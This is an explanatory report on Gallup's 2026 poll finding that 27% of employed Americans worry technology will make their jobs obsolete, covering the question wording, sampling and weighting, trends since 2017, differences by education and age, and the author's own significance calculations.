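# Gallup's 2026 finding that more US workers fear losing their jobs to technology

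## What Gallup asked and what it found

Each August, the American polling company Gallup telephones a sample of US adults for its Work and Education poll. In most years since 2017, it has asked those with jobs whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published on September 15, reports that 27% worry about this, up seven percentage points in a year. That is a new high and about double the 13% recorded in 2017, according to a summary by the news agency dpa-AFX.

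A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 27% is seven points. That is much bigger than a 7% rise, because the worried group grew by about a third. The trade publication HR Dive confused the two when it covered the 2023 reading, in which the worried share went from 15% to 22%. It reported that the number of worried workers "rose by 7%", when the number had grown by nearly half.

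Gallup also asks workers about other threats to their jobs. In 2026, 33% worried about losing benefits and 24% about a layoff, according to Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russia's state news agency. Worry about technology, at 27%, now ranks between the two. Sputnik gives a single figure of 21% for lower wages or shorter hours, which Gallup treats as separate items. Worries other than technology hardly changed over the year.

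### The wording

Interviewers ask people with jobs whether they are "worried or not worried" about each item on a list "happening to you, personally, in the near future". One item, the obsolescence question, is "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". Gallup (2023) printed this wording in that year's topline, which lists each question with its answers. When Gallup first asked the question in 2017, the item read "obsolete or unnecessary".

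Gallup's question allowed only two answers, "worried" or "not worried". Someone who loses sleep over the subject counts the same as someone who feels a little uneasy when asked, and a slightly calmer person may choose "not worried". The 27% therefore does not measure how strongly people feel. Other pollsters ask about degrees of concern. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reported that 7% of adults were very concerned about AI taking their job in 2026 and another 16% were somewhat concerned. Verasight also named AI and a calendar year, and it included people without jobs, so its total of 23% cannot be used to check Gallup's 27%.

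The phrase "to you, personally" excludes opinions about the economy at large, which differ greatly from workers' fears about their own jobs. In a separate study by Gallup and Bentley University, cited by dpa-AFX, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the total number of US jobs over the next decade, but a person can expect that and still feel quite safe at work.

The phrase "in the near future" has no date attached, so some workers may have next year in mind and others the rest of the decade. Gallup's article on the 2023 result, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, took the phrase to mean that the threat was imminent, and said that fewer than one in four workers thought it was. That is a stretch, partly because the date is vague and partly because worrying about something is different from believing it will happen. A worker with a mortgage might put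 the chance of obsolescence at one in ten and worry a good deal, while a colleague about to retire might think it certain and not worry at all. The consulting firm Korn Ferry went further in *Are We Becoming Professionally Obsolete?* (2026), describing the 22% who worried in 2023 as workers who "think they will be phased out".

The vaguest word in the question is probably "obsolete". Interviewers don't define it, so a worker could take it to mean that the employer will let people go, that the job will survive with different duties, or that a skill will stop commanding good pay. Gallup asks separately about layoffs, but it doesn't ask whether workers expect to be dismissed because their jobs become obsolete. Even if every worker who feared a layoff in 2026 also feared obsolescence, about three in a hundred workers would have feared obsolescence alone. The real number could be much higher,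 because some workers may have feared a layoff but not obsolescence.

Gallup asks about "technology" without mentioning AI. A warehouse worker may answer "worried" because of robots, a cashier because of self-checkout machines and a copywriter because of chatbots. Gallup was already asking about this five years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It nevertheless lists the 27% on its *Artificial Intelligence* topic page, and HR Dive described the worried workers of 2023 as concerned about "being replaced by AI". Most worried workers may well have AI in mind now, but their answers alone cannot confirm it.

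The technology item also comes late in the list. In the 2023 poll, interviewers asked about layoffs, hours, wages and benefits in a shuffled order before the last two items, jobs moving overseas and technology. Hearing the other items first might make people more likely to say they worry about technology, or it might make technology seem minor by comparison. As long as Gallup keeps the order the same, this should affect the level of worry more than the change from one year to the next.

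### The August 2026 poll

The Work and Education poll is part of the Gallup Poll Social Series, a set of telephone polls. Gallup gives each month its own theme and repeats the core questions in the same order every year, so that seasonal swings and question order are not mistaken for changes in opinion. According to the labor-union results from the latest poll (Gallup, 2026), the previous year's interviews took place on August 1–20, 2025.

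For the new poll, Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults across all 50 states and the District of Columbia between August 3 and August 24. The 27% figure covers only the 507 who worked full or part time, according to Gallup's method statement (2026). That is about 137 people before any statistical adjustment. Press reports often give the size of the full sample instead. Sputnik mentioned only the 1,200 adults and wrote of "Americans" in general, and in 2023 HR Dive wrote of more than 1,000 workers when 491 had answered the question.

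Gallup finds respondents by random-digit dialing, in which a computer generates the telephone numbers to call. It sets quotas of 80% cellphone and 20% landline respondents. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the household member with the next birthday, to avoid interviewing only people who tend to answer the phone. This produces a probability sample, in which the pollster selects people by chance and can calculate their odds of selection. The pollster can't calculate those odds for an online poll open to anyone. Gallup says it aims to get the same opinions from a sample that it would get by interviewing everyone in the country.

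Many people do not answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Gallup corrects for some of this by weighting, counting some people's answers more and others' less until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density and type of phone service. In 2026 it also matched on party identification, which was not in the 2023 method statement. If anxious people are more willing to stay on the line than calmer people of the same age, education and party, weighting will not correct for that.

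In January 2024 Gallup also moved all its US telephone interviewing from its own call center to an outside company, ReconMR. Two call centers can get slightly different answers with the same script, which pollsters call a house effect. Gallup ran both centers side by side in three months of 2023 and found no statistically significant difference on most results. The 2025 and 2026 polls both came after the move, so it cannot explain the rise between them, but it might slightly affect comparisons with 2023 and earlier.

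Even random samples drawn in the same way give somewhat different percentages. Pollsters express this variation as a margin of error, usually at 95% confidence. This means that if they drew many samples and put the margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true figure. Gallup gives a maximum margin of six percentage points either way for the 507 workers, compared with four for the full sample of 1,200. Six points either side of 27% gives a range of 21% to 33%, though the actual range is a little narrower because the margin is widest for results near 50%. The margin accounts for chance in who was sampled and for the effect of weighting, but not for errors caused by people misunderstanding the question.

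Gallup asks this question only of people with jobs, so the 27% excludes anyone whom technology has already put out of work. The figure could even fall as a result of job losses, if the most worried workers lost their jobs and found no others. In a separate survey in February 2026, Gallup heard from 660 people who were unemployed after their employers had eliminated their jobs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. Only about 1% of laid-off workers directly blamed AI, though Gallup's researchers cautioned that employers may not always tell people when AI played a part.

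### Displacement, exposure and "FOBO"

Displacement is the loss of a job because technology now does the work. A worker can fear it for years without it happening. According to dpa-AFX's summary, Gallup says worry appears to be outpacing actual displacement by AI.

AI exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job losses, because a highly exposed worker may just get through the same work faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an estimate that about 6.1 million US workers are both heavily exposed and poorly equipped to adapt, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs. Exposed workers with savings and transferable skills have a much better chance of finding other work.

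"FOBO" stands for fear of becoming obsolete. Gallup used the nickname in a 2023 article, and Thier (2023), in *Thanks to A.I., workers are struggling with “FOBO”*, expanded it as fear of being obsolete. Korn Ferry presented it as the successor to FOMO, the fear of missing out. The nickname has no fixed definition, so two "FOBO" percentages may measure different things. HCAMag's *What's 'FOBO'?* reported that 58% of workers had FOBO, citing an August 2026 report by the testing organization ETS, which was based on a Harris Poll survey of more than 15,000 adults. That is more than twice Gallup's figure, but the two surveys asked different questions.

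### Gallup's other survey of workers

Gallup also runs a much larger survey of employees, and the two are easy to confuse because both deal with technology and job loss. The Gallup workforce survey goes out every quarter to employed members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group that Gallup recruited by random methods and surveys mainly online. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported the February 2026 results. The Associated Press story on them (Sanders, 2026) gave a margin of error of 0.9 points, and Carrier Management (2026) published a fuller version of the question.

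| | Work and Education poll | Gallup workforce survey |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every August | Every quarter |
| Respondents | A new random telephone sample | Members of a standing panel |
| Workers answering | 507 (August 2026) | 23,717 (February 2026) |
| Margin of error | ±6 points | ±0.9 points |
| What workers judge | Whether they worry about their job becoming obsolete | How likely it is that their job will be eliminated |
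| Cause in the question | Technology | New technology, automation, robots or AI |
| Period | The near future | The next five years |
| Result | 27% worried | 18% very or somewhat likely |

The 18% reported in April measures how many workers thought job loss was likely, while the 27% reported in September measures how many worried about it, so the two figures don't show that fear rose nine points in five months. Kemp's article also contains an unrelated 27%, the share of employees at AI-adopting organizations who said their workplace had changed in disruptive ways to a large or very large extent.

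The interviewing method is another obstacle, because people can answer a question differently when they read it on a screen than when they hear it from a stranger on the phone. Gallup has tested its monthly polls in both forms since 2021 and concluded that moving online could shift the results for many of its long-running questions. It therefore still conducts the August poll by telephone, even though calls have become harder and more expensive to complete.

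Gallup can survey the same workers repeatedly through its panel, and Makridis used four waves of panel data to study fear of job loss in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. The August poll reaches different people each year, so the rise from 20% to 27% shows that a larger share of workers worry, but not how many individuals became worried, how many stopped worrying, or how much the workforce itself changed between the two polls.

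## How the worry has changed since 2017, and among whom

Gallup has asked workers the obsolescence question at least seven times. The table shows the share who worried each time, with separate figures for workers with and without a college degree where available.

| August of | All workers | College graduates | Workers without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| 2018 | 15% | – | – |
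| 2019 | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| 2021 | 15% | 8% | 22% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| 2025 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 2026 | 27% | 25% | 29% |

The 2025 education figures were calculated from dpa-AFX's report that worry rose six points among graduates, to 25%, and eight points among everyone else, to 29%. The 2017 education figures come from Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malay-language news story that appears to attach its numbers to the wrong groups. It reports that graduates were more worried in both 2017 and 2026, but dpa-AFX's 2026 figures and Gallup's reports from 2019, 2021 and 2023 all show graduates worrying less.

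The series also has gaps. In 2020 Gallup kept its questions about layoffs, hours, wages and benefits but left out technology and jobs moving overseas, so there is no way to tell whether the pandemic made workers more nervous about technology. In 2022 it left out the whole list. dpa-AFX's summary goes from the 2023 figures to the 2025 ones, so Gallup probably skipped 2024 too. That would fit the every-other-year pattern after 2019, although a short summary could easily omit a reading.

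### The overall trend

When Gallup first asked the question, news about automation mostly covered robots and self-driving cars. Gallup (2017) cited a forecast by the research firm Forrester that robots would replace 6% of US jobs by 2021, including those of customer service representatives and, eventually, taxi and truck drivers. Workers seemed fairly relaxed about losing their jobs to technology. Of the six threats on Gallup's list, only jobs moving overseas worried fewer of them.

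The worried share changed little over the next four years. It rose to 17% in 2019 and was back at 15% in 2021, but chance alone could explain such small changes. Gallup's *U.S. Workers' Job Worries Easing; Still Above 2019 Levels* (2021) reported an average of 15% since 2017 and described worry about technology as relatively muted.

By August 2023 the figure had reached 22%. Gallup pointed to the release of ChatGPT the previous November, which had made it obvious that software could write prose and computer code. This is plausible, but 15 of the 24 months between the two readings came before the release, and without a 2022 reading nobody can say how much of the increase had already happened.

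Worry then levelled off. The share of workers who were worried was 22% in 2023 and 20% in 2025, a difference that may not reflect a real decline. It then rose seven points to 27% in 2026, the first one-year change Gallup has been able to report since 2019. The share had also risen seven points between 2021 and 2023, from 15% to 22%, but that rise may have taken up to two years.

How big the increase looks depends a lot on the starting year:

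- Since 2025, worry has risen seven points in one year.
- Since 2023, it has risen five points in three years, or less than two points a year.
- Since 2021, it has risen twelve points.
- Since 2017, it has risen fourteen points.

The increase looks fastest when measured from 2025, partly because that year's reading was slightly low. It is largest when measured from 2017, but 12 of those 14 points came after 2021. The 2017 question's broader wording should not exaggerate the increase, since it would, if anything, have led more workers to say they were worried that year.

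The 2017 report also includes a Gallup poll from May of that year, in which 13% of workers thought they were very or somewhat likely to lose their job to technology within five years. Gallup's workforce survey now asks a similar question. In the August 2017 poll, the same percentage worried about their job becoming obsolete. By 2026, 18% thought they were likely to lose their job and 27% were worried about obsolescence. Worry has therefore grown a good deal more than expectation, although Gallup's change of survey methods makes the size of the difference uncertain. Workers in 2017 were also much less confident about the longer term, with 26% believing technology would eliminate their job within 20 years.

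### Graduates and everyone else

Between 2021 and 2023, the share of college graduates who worried about losing their jobs to technology rose from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, it rose from 22% to 24%, according to Axios' *New office lingo* (2023). Gallup attributed almost all of the overall rise to graduates.

By a rough calculation, graduates accounted for about four fifths of the increase. They made up about 40% of the 2023 sample after weighting, so their twelve-point rise added nearly five points to the overall figure. The two-point rise among the other 60% added a little over one point.

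The latest rise was different in that worry went up among both groups, and more among workers without a degree. If the mix of workers was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, those without a degree contributed about two thirds of the increase. Gallup commented, as dpa-AFX reported it, that the increase is "especially notable among younger and college-educated workers". That describes the period since 2021, when graduates' worry tripled, better than it describes the past year.

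Between 2017 and 2026, worry rose by fifteen points among graduates and fourteen among workers without a degree, but the increases came at different times. Among workers without a degree, it rose from 15% to 21% between 2017 and 2019, well before anyone was using a chatbot at work. It hardly changed among graduates in those years, which is partly why the overall figure looked flat. By 2023 the increase among graduates had caught up, and worry has since risen by five points in both groups.

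These groups are small, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the gap has narrowed too much to dismiss. It was about fourteen points in 2021 and has been no more than four in any reading since.

The category "workers without a degree" also combines groups with different levels of worry. In 2023, 32% of workers with a high school education or less worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 16% of those with some college and 20% of graduates. The 32% is a rough estimate because Gallup interviewed only 78 workers in that group. Still, it suggests that the least educated workers were the most worried in 2023, although the news coverage was about rising worry among graduates.

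TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) misreported the 2026 education figures, saying that worry among graduates had jumped from 25% to 29% in a year. The 29% was the 2026 figure for non-graduates. Worry among graduates rose from 19% to 25%, so the article overstated the level and understated the increase.

### Younger and older workers

Worry now differs more by age than by education. In 2026, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. Gallup says the two groups were similarly worried in 2017 and 2018, but worry has since grown among younger workers and stayed generally steady among older ones.

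The age gap was already visible in 2021, when the figures were 18% and 13%. Gallup reported no meaningful age difference in worry about technology that year, but in a 2023 article it described a generational gap as "evident in 2021". The five-point difference was probably too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

Gallup has not always divided workers at 45. Its figures for 2019 and 2023 use three age groups:

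| Age | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 22% | 28% |
| 35–54 | 19% | 23% |
| 55 and over | 6% | 14% |

In these figures, the gap in worry between the youngest and oldest groups was sixteen points in 2019 and fourteen in 2023, so it predates ChatGPT. It appears to have narrowed in 2021, when both groups under 55 stood at 17%, according to HR Dive, and then widened again. People aged 55 and over were the least worried in 2023, but the share of them who were worried had more than doubled since 2019.

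Astro Awani also reports that worry among workers under 45 has risen 24 points since 2017 and eight points since 2025, which would put it at about 10% in 2017 and 26% in 2025. If 26% of younger workers but only 20% of all workers were worried in 2025, the figure for older workers must have been around 13%, and their 19% in 2026 would be a clear increase. Rounding could shift that estimate by a couple of points, and a story that mixed up the education groups may contain other mistakes. If the figures are right, though, "generally steady" describes older workers over the whole nine years but not over the last one, when worry rose in both age groups.

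### Income, race and sex

For 2026, the available figures cover only education and age. The most recent breakdown by income, race and sex is from 2023.

Income made the biggest difference. Among workers with household incomes below $50,000, 36% worried about obsolescence, compared with 21% of those between $50,000 and $100,000 and 17% of those above $100,000. The order was the same in 2019, when Gallup used $40,000 as the lower dividing line and found 34%, 16% and 9%, though inflation and the different brackets prevent an exact comparison.

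Gallup also found that worry rose more between 2021 and 2023 among workers with incomes below $100,000 than among those with higher incomes. This probably fits the finding about graduates, who tend to earn more, because much of the new worry came from graduates on middle incomes, perhaps those early in their careers. That explanation is a guess, since Gallup did not publish figures for education and income combined.

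Worry about obsolescence also rose sharply among White workers, a change that Gallup's 2023 article did not mention. It went from 9% in 2021 to 19% in 2023, while the figure for non-White workers was 28% in both years. As with education, the increase was mostly in the group that had been less worried. The two patterns may partly overlap, since White workers are more likely than non-White workers to have a degree.

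Men and women were about equally likely to worry in 2023 (22% and 23%), and both figures had risen by the same amount since 2021. Worry also varied little by political party, with 21% of Republicans, 21% of Democrats and 24% of independents worried.

In the 2019 report, workers paid by the hour were about twice as likely to worry as those on a salary, at 21% and 10%. Parents of children under 18 were more likely to worry than other workers, at 22% and 14%, and people in households with a union member were less likely to worry than those without one, at 12% and 18%. White-collar and blue-collar workers were nearly level, at 16% and 18%, so how people were paid seems to have mattered more than the type of work they did.

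One reason may be that some people worry about everything on the list. In 2019, workers with household incomes below $40,000 were the most worried about all six threats, and 38% of them feared a layoff. Someone with little money and an insecure job has reason to worry about most of the items, including technology.

### The other five worries

Gallup has asked about most of the other threats for much longer than about technology, so we can see what a large change in this poll looks like. The 2026 figures for these worries are from Sputnik, which gives a single figure for wages and hours, so the table repeats it in both rows.

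| Worry | Highest before 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced benefits | 46% (2009) | 32% | 23% | 30% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| Job obsolete because of technology | – | 13% | 17% | – | 15% | 22% | 27% |
| Layoff | 31% (2009) | 19% | 15% | 27% | 18% | 20% | 24% |
| Reduced wages | 33% (2011) | 19% | 16% | 28% | 23% | 24% | 21% |
| Reduced hours | 30% (2011) | 16% | 15% | 27% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
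| Jobs moved overseas | 13% (2011) | 9% | 9% | – | 11% | 7% | – |

Worries about layoffs, hours, wages and benefits rise when the economy weakens. Between August 2008 and August 2009, as the Great Recession took hold, the share of workers who feared a layoff rose from 15% to 31%, and the share who feared a benefit cut rose from 27% to 46%. All four worries stayed high until 2013. They rose sharply again in the first summer of the pandemic, when worry about layoffs nearly doubled in a year, but most of that increase had gone by 2021. A seven-point rise in a year is substantial, but this poll has recorded much larger ones.

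Worry about technology has behaved differently so far. In 2019, when unemployment was low, it was at its highest yet, while the other worries were at or near their lowest levels. From 2021 to 2023 it was the only one of the six with a statistically significant rise. In 2026 it rose again, while Gallup described the four economic worries as largely stable. It also fell only slightly after its first jump, whereas worry about layoffs dropped nine points in the year after its pandemic peak. But Gallup has never published a technology reading from the middle of a downturn, because it left the item out in 2020, so no one knows how much a recession would increase this worry.

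Worry about layoffs was "largely stable" over the past year, but at 24% it is four points higher than in 2023 and higher than in any reading from 2014 to 2023 except the pandemic one. Workers have become somewhat more nervous about losing their jobs in general, and some of the rise in worry about technology could be part of that.

Technology now ranks second among workers' job worries, behind benefit cuts. The press summaries give no 2026 figure for jobs moving overseas, but that worry has never been above 13%, so it almost certainly ranks lower.

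Technology ranks second among workers' job worries, as it did in 2019, but the share worried about it has risen from 17% to 27%. It ranked second in 2019 because so few workers were worried about anything else, then fell to fifth in 2021 and was third in 2023. The current 27% equals the share who feared a layoff in August 2020 and is below the 31% who did in August 2009.

In 2021, 9% of graduates feared a layoff and 7% feared obsolescence, according to the figures Gallup published at the time. By 2023, 14% feared a layoff and 20% feared obsolescence, so at least 6% feared obsolescence but not a layoff. Among workers with a high school education or less, the two fears were almost equally common, at 29% and 32%.

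## How far the poll can show a rise

Gallup's six-point margin of error describes the uncertainty in a single poll, so it can't be compared directly with the seven-point rise. The rise is the difference between two polls, each with its own error. By chance, the 20% in 2025 may have been too low and the 27% in 2026 too high.

Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Gallup reported that the 2023 rise passed this test, but the dpa-AFX summary of Saad doesn't mention a test for the 2026 rise. The calculations below are therefore this report's own and use Gallup's rounded percentages and sample sizes.

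### What 507 interviews are worth

In the simplest kind of poll, every worker has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. With 507 workers, the maximum margin of error for a simple random sample, which applies to a result of 50%, would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{507}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a poll result and the true figure when chance is the only source of error. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence level.

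Weighting raises Gallup's margin of error from 4.35 points, the margin for a simple random sample of 507, to six points. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the sampling variance. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect here is (6 ÷ 4.35)², or about 1.9. Gallup rounds its margins to whole points, so the unrounded margin could be anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 and the design effect from 1.6 to 2.2. At 1.9, the 507 interviews contain about as much information as 267 from a simple random sample.

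The 2023 poll shows how weighting reduces precision. Gallup interviewed 78 workers with a high school education or less and weighted them to count as 156, while 239 college graduates counted as 210. Each worker in the less educated group had more than twice the influence of a graduate, so a few unusual answers among those 78 people could shift the total noticeably. By a standard approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish, the adjustment for education alone would produce a design effect of about 1.15. Adjusting for other characteristics can make the weights more uneven.

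Gallup's margins for other groups help narrow the range. In the August 2026 poll, the margins are four points for all 1,200 adults, five for each random half of the sample and eight for 233 parents. If one design effect applied to every group, including workers, only values between about 1.6 and 1.75 would fit all of these rounded margins. The seven groups in Gallup's April 2026 poll on personal finance, which include retirees and homeowners, give almost the same range. This suggests 1.9 is a little too high, although the design effect could be larger for workers than for other groups.

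The same method gives a design effect of 1.3 to 1.55 for 2023. The 2026 poll therefore seems slightly less precise than the 2023 poll, even though Gallup interviewed 16 more workers. Neither range is unusual. *Americans Anxious About Economy*, from the American survey firm SSRS, lists design effects of 1.29 to 1.54 for surveys of about 1,000 adults, most of whom answered online. The margins of error for Gallup's own web survey in August 2026 imply a design effect of 1.4 to 1.7.

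### The rise from 2025 to 2026

To compare two polls, we need the standard error of the difference between them:

$$SE = \sqrt{D\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}\right]}$$

Here *D* is the design effect, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two results written as decimals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of workers interviewed.

The number of workers in the 2025 poll has to be estimated. Fox 32 Chicago's *Americans' support for capitalism drops to new low, poll finds* (2025) gives the full sample as 1,094 adults. Workers made up 48% of the adults Gallup interviewed in August 2023 and 42% in August 2026, which would mean between about 460 and 530 workers in 2025. With 500 workers and a design effect of 1.9, the calculation is

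$$\sqrt{1.9\left[\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{500} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{507}\right]} \approx 0.037$$

The seven-point rise has a standard error of 3.7 points. Its 95% margin of error is therefore 7.2 points, and the interval runs from about zero to 14 points. The z-score is 1.9, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If worry had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by seven points or more about 6% of the time.

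The result is so close to the threshold that small uncertainties decide which side it falls on:

- **Design effect:** A value of 1.6 gives a z-score of 2.1, which is significant, and 2.2 gives 1.8, which is not. The dividing line is at about 1.8.
- **Rounding:** Two results that round to 20% and 27% could be anywhere from six to eight points apart. At a design effect of 1.9, that alone moves the z-score from 1.6 to 2.2.
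- **Workers in 2025:** Using 460 or 530 instead of 500 changes the z-score by less than 0.05.

Gallup could calculate the exact z-score from its unrounded data, but this would hardly change how we should read the result, because z-scores of 1.9 and 2.0 are almost equally strong evidence. Seven points is still the best single estimate of the rise. A true rise of three or eleven points would also fit the data well, while a true rise of zero would only barely fit.

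Gallup also asked about several worries, and the one that rose most made the headline. If six unrelated worries had all stayed the same, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would show a statistically significant change. The real chance is lower because the same people tend to worry about several things. Technology had also already stood out in 2023, so it was not a random choice. In Gallup's much larger workforce survey, the share of workers expecting to lose their job to technology also rose, from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026 (LatestLY, 2026).

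The 2025 reading may also have been low by chance, which would exaggerate any rise measured from it. The 2023 and 2025 polls combined give an average of 21% from about 990 workers. The 27% in 2026 is six points higher, with a z-score of about 1.85, so the evidence for a rise is about as strong with this larger baseline as with 2025 alone.

### Longer periods and smaller groups

The table below repeats the calculation for other comparisons, with a design effect of 1.9 throughout.

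| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, 2025 to 2026 | +7 | 3.7 | 0 to 14 | 1.9 |
| All workers, 2023 to 2026 | +5 | 3.7 | −2 to 12 | 1.3 |
| All workers, 2021 to 2026 | +12 | 3.5 | 5 to 19 | 3.4 |
| All workers, 2017 to 2026 | +14 | 3.4 | 7 to 21 | 4.1 |
| All workers, 2021 to 2023 | +7 | 3.4 | 0 to 14 | 2.1 |
| Graduates, 2021 to 2023 | +12 | 4.3 | 4 to 20 | 2.8 |
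| Graduates, 2025 to 2026 | +6 | 5.2 | −4 to 16 | 1.2 |
| Workers without a degree, 2025 to 2026 | +8 | 5.4 | −3 to 19 | 1.5 |
| Workers under 45 compared with older workers, 2026 | +15 | 5.4 | 4 to 26 | 2.8 |

The table uses Gallup's sample sizes for all workers in 2017, 2023 and 2026, and assumes 500 workers for 2021 and 2025. For education, it uses the group sizes in Gallup's 2023 topline, 239 graduates and 245 workers without a degree. For age, it assumes 250 workers on each side of 45. This is roughly in line with the 2023 sample, which had 133 workers aged 18 to 34, 218 aged 35 to 54 and 132 aged 55 or over.

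Chance is a very poor explanation for the increase since 2017. If nothing had changed, a z-score of 4 would occur less than once in ten thousand polls, and no plausible design effect would bring it close to 1.96. The four readings from 2017 to 2021 average 15% and the three since then average 23%, so the result doesn't depend on one low reading in 2017 or one high reading in 2026. The difference between these averages has a z-score of about 4.3, assuming 500 workers in each poll without a published sample size.

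The increase since 2023 is much less certain, because a five-point rise over three years could easily be due to chance. If the 2025 reading was unusually low, the poll provides only weak evidence that worry has risen since the first jump.

The rise from 2021 to 2023 is significant in the table, as Gallup reported, but only narrowly. The design effect of 1.9 is too high for that period, and a value of 1.5 would raise the z-score to about 2.3. The rise was seven points both then and in 2026, but the evidence was stronger in 2023 because the weights were less uneven and because percentages near 15% vary less from sample to sample than percentages near 25%.

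For graduates, the data support the jump from 8% to 20% much better than the six-point rise over the past year. The 2026 poll also can't show whether worry rose faster among workers with or without a degree. The two-point difference between their increases has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so estimates of how much each group contributed to the latest rise are very unreliable.

The evidence for an age gap is stronger, because its interval stays above zero. The gap's size is uncertain, since the interval includes gaps of both five and 25 points. It is also hard to show that the gap has grown since 2021. The measured gap rose from five points to 15, but the z-score for that change is only about 1.4, because each of the four percentages used to calculate it comes from about 250 people.

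### What the other worries can rule out

A general change of mood, or a sample that happened to include too many anxious people, could explain some of the rise. Either should have raised the other job worries too, because the same workers answered all the questions. The economic worries jumped together in 2020, but Saad found them largely stable in 2026.

The 2023 figures show why an unlucky sample would probably have left traces elsewhere. Gallup doesn't list income among its weights, so a sample can end up with too many low-income workers. In 2023, these were the shares of workers who worried about each item, in households with incomes below $50,000 and above $100,000:

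| Worry | Below $50,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced benefits | 46% | 21% |
| Reduced hours | 38% | 13% |
| Layoff | 37% | 15% |
| Job obsolete because of technology | 36% | 17% |
| Reduced wages | 33% | 20% |

If another 5% of the sample had come from the lower income group instead of the higher one, worry about technology would have risen by only about one point, and worry about layoffs, hours and benefits by slightly more. If the sample had included enough extra low-income workers to raise worry about technology by seven points, the other three worries would have shown an obvious jump too.

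Questions outside the job list also show little sign of a general surge in worry. In April 2026, Gallup asked adults about nine personal financial worries, such as medical costs, monthly bills and retirement savings. Six had risen since April 2025 and three had fallen, and the average increase was about one point. In the August 2026 poll, 37% of adults were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member would become a victim of terrorism, compared with 36% in 2021.

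These comparisons make a general rise in gloom less likely, but they don't rule it out. "Largely stable" could include a modest increase. The standard error for a one-year change in worry about layoffs is nearly four points, so Gallup could easily miss a real rise of four or five. Since 2023, worry about layoffs has risen four points, nearly as much as the five-point rise in worry about technology.

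Other surveys did find people becoming gloomier about work. In SSRS's *Economic Attitudes Survey Wave 6 Topline* (2026), the share of adults who rated their job stability as good or very good fell from 50% in August 2025 to 44% in June 2026. However, the share was 46% in March 2025, so starting from the high point in August makes the fall look steeper. Boston 25 News' *Despite a seemingly solid job market, American confidence in the economy* reported that an index of employee confidence from the job site Glassdoor had reached its third record low of 2026. Glassdoor's chief economist, Daniel Zhao, said workers were becoming more anxious about everything from layoffs to AI.

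General unease might also affect answers to some of Gallup's questions more than others. A worker who feels uncertain about the future may have read a lot about AI but have no reason to expect a cut in benefits, and so may report worry only about technology. The rise would then partly reflect a darker mood, even if answers to the other questions stayed stable.

In the April poll, worry about paying for children's college was up from 33% to 40% in a year, while most other financial worries barely moved. Part of that rise came from fewer people saying the question didn't apply to them. Changes in who has a job could affect the technology figure in a similar way.

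### Errors outside the margin

Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add errors that the margin of error doesn't include. Such an error could explain the rise only if it changed between polls.

**Non-response.** Gallup's method statement gives no response rate for the August poll. American telephone polls have commonly had single-digit response rates since the late 2010s, so the people who answer are a small minority of those Gallup tries to reach. Gallup completed the 2017 poll in five days, but the 2023 and 2026 polls each took about three weeks, which also suggests that interviews have become harder to get.

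A low response rate biases the result only if worried and calm workers differ in how willing they are to take part. Suppose the true share of worried workers had stayed at 20% and both groups had been equally willing to answer in 2025. For the poll to show 27% in 2026, worried workers would have had to become about one and a half times as likely as calm workers to complete an interview. That is a very large change for one year, with the same outside company making the calls. If worried workers became 10% more likely to respond, which is more plausible, the result would rise by about 1.6 points. Non-response could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

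Gallup's topline marks 2017 as the only year in which the question said "obsolete or unnecessary", although Gallup's 2019 article still used the longer phrase to describe the series. Worry went from 13% to 15% after Gallup shortened the question, a difference chance could easily explain. Worry also rose 12 points from 2018 to 2026, with a z-score of about 3.4, so the long-term conclusion doesn't depend on the 2017 reading. The wording change doesn't affect the one-year rise.

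Gallup asks about technology and jobs moving overseas last, after other threats to people's jobs. If hearing about the other threats first had made people increasingly worried each year, worry about both should have risen. But between 2021 and 2023, worry about technology rose while worry about jobs moving overseas fell from 11% to 7%. Question order is therefore unlikely to explain the first jump in worry about technology. It could explain the second only if Gallup changed the order or the earlier questions began to affect people differently.

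Gallup added party identification to its weights sometime between August 2023 and April 2026. It now adjusts each sample to match the average party split in its three most recent polls. If the change came after August 2025, it could have affected the one-year comparison.

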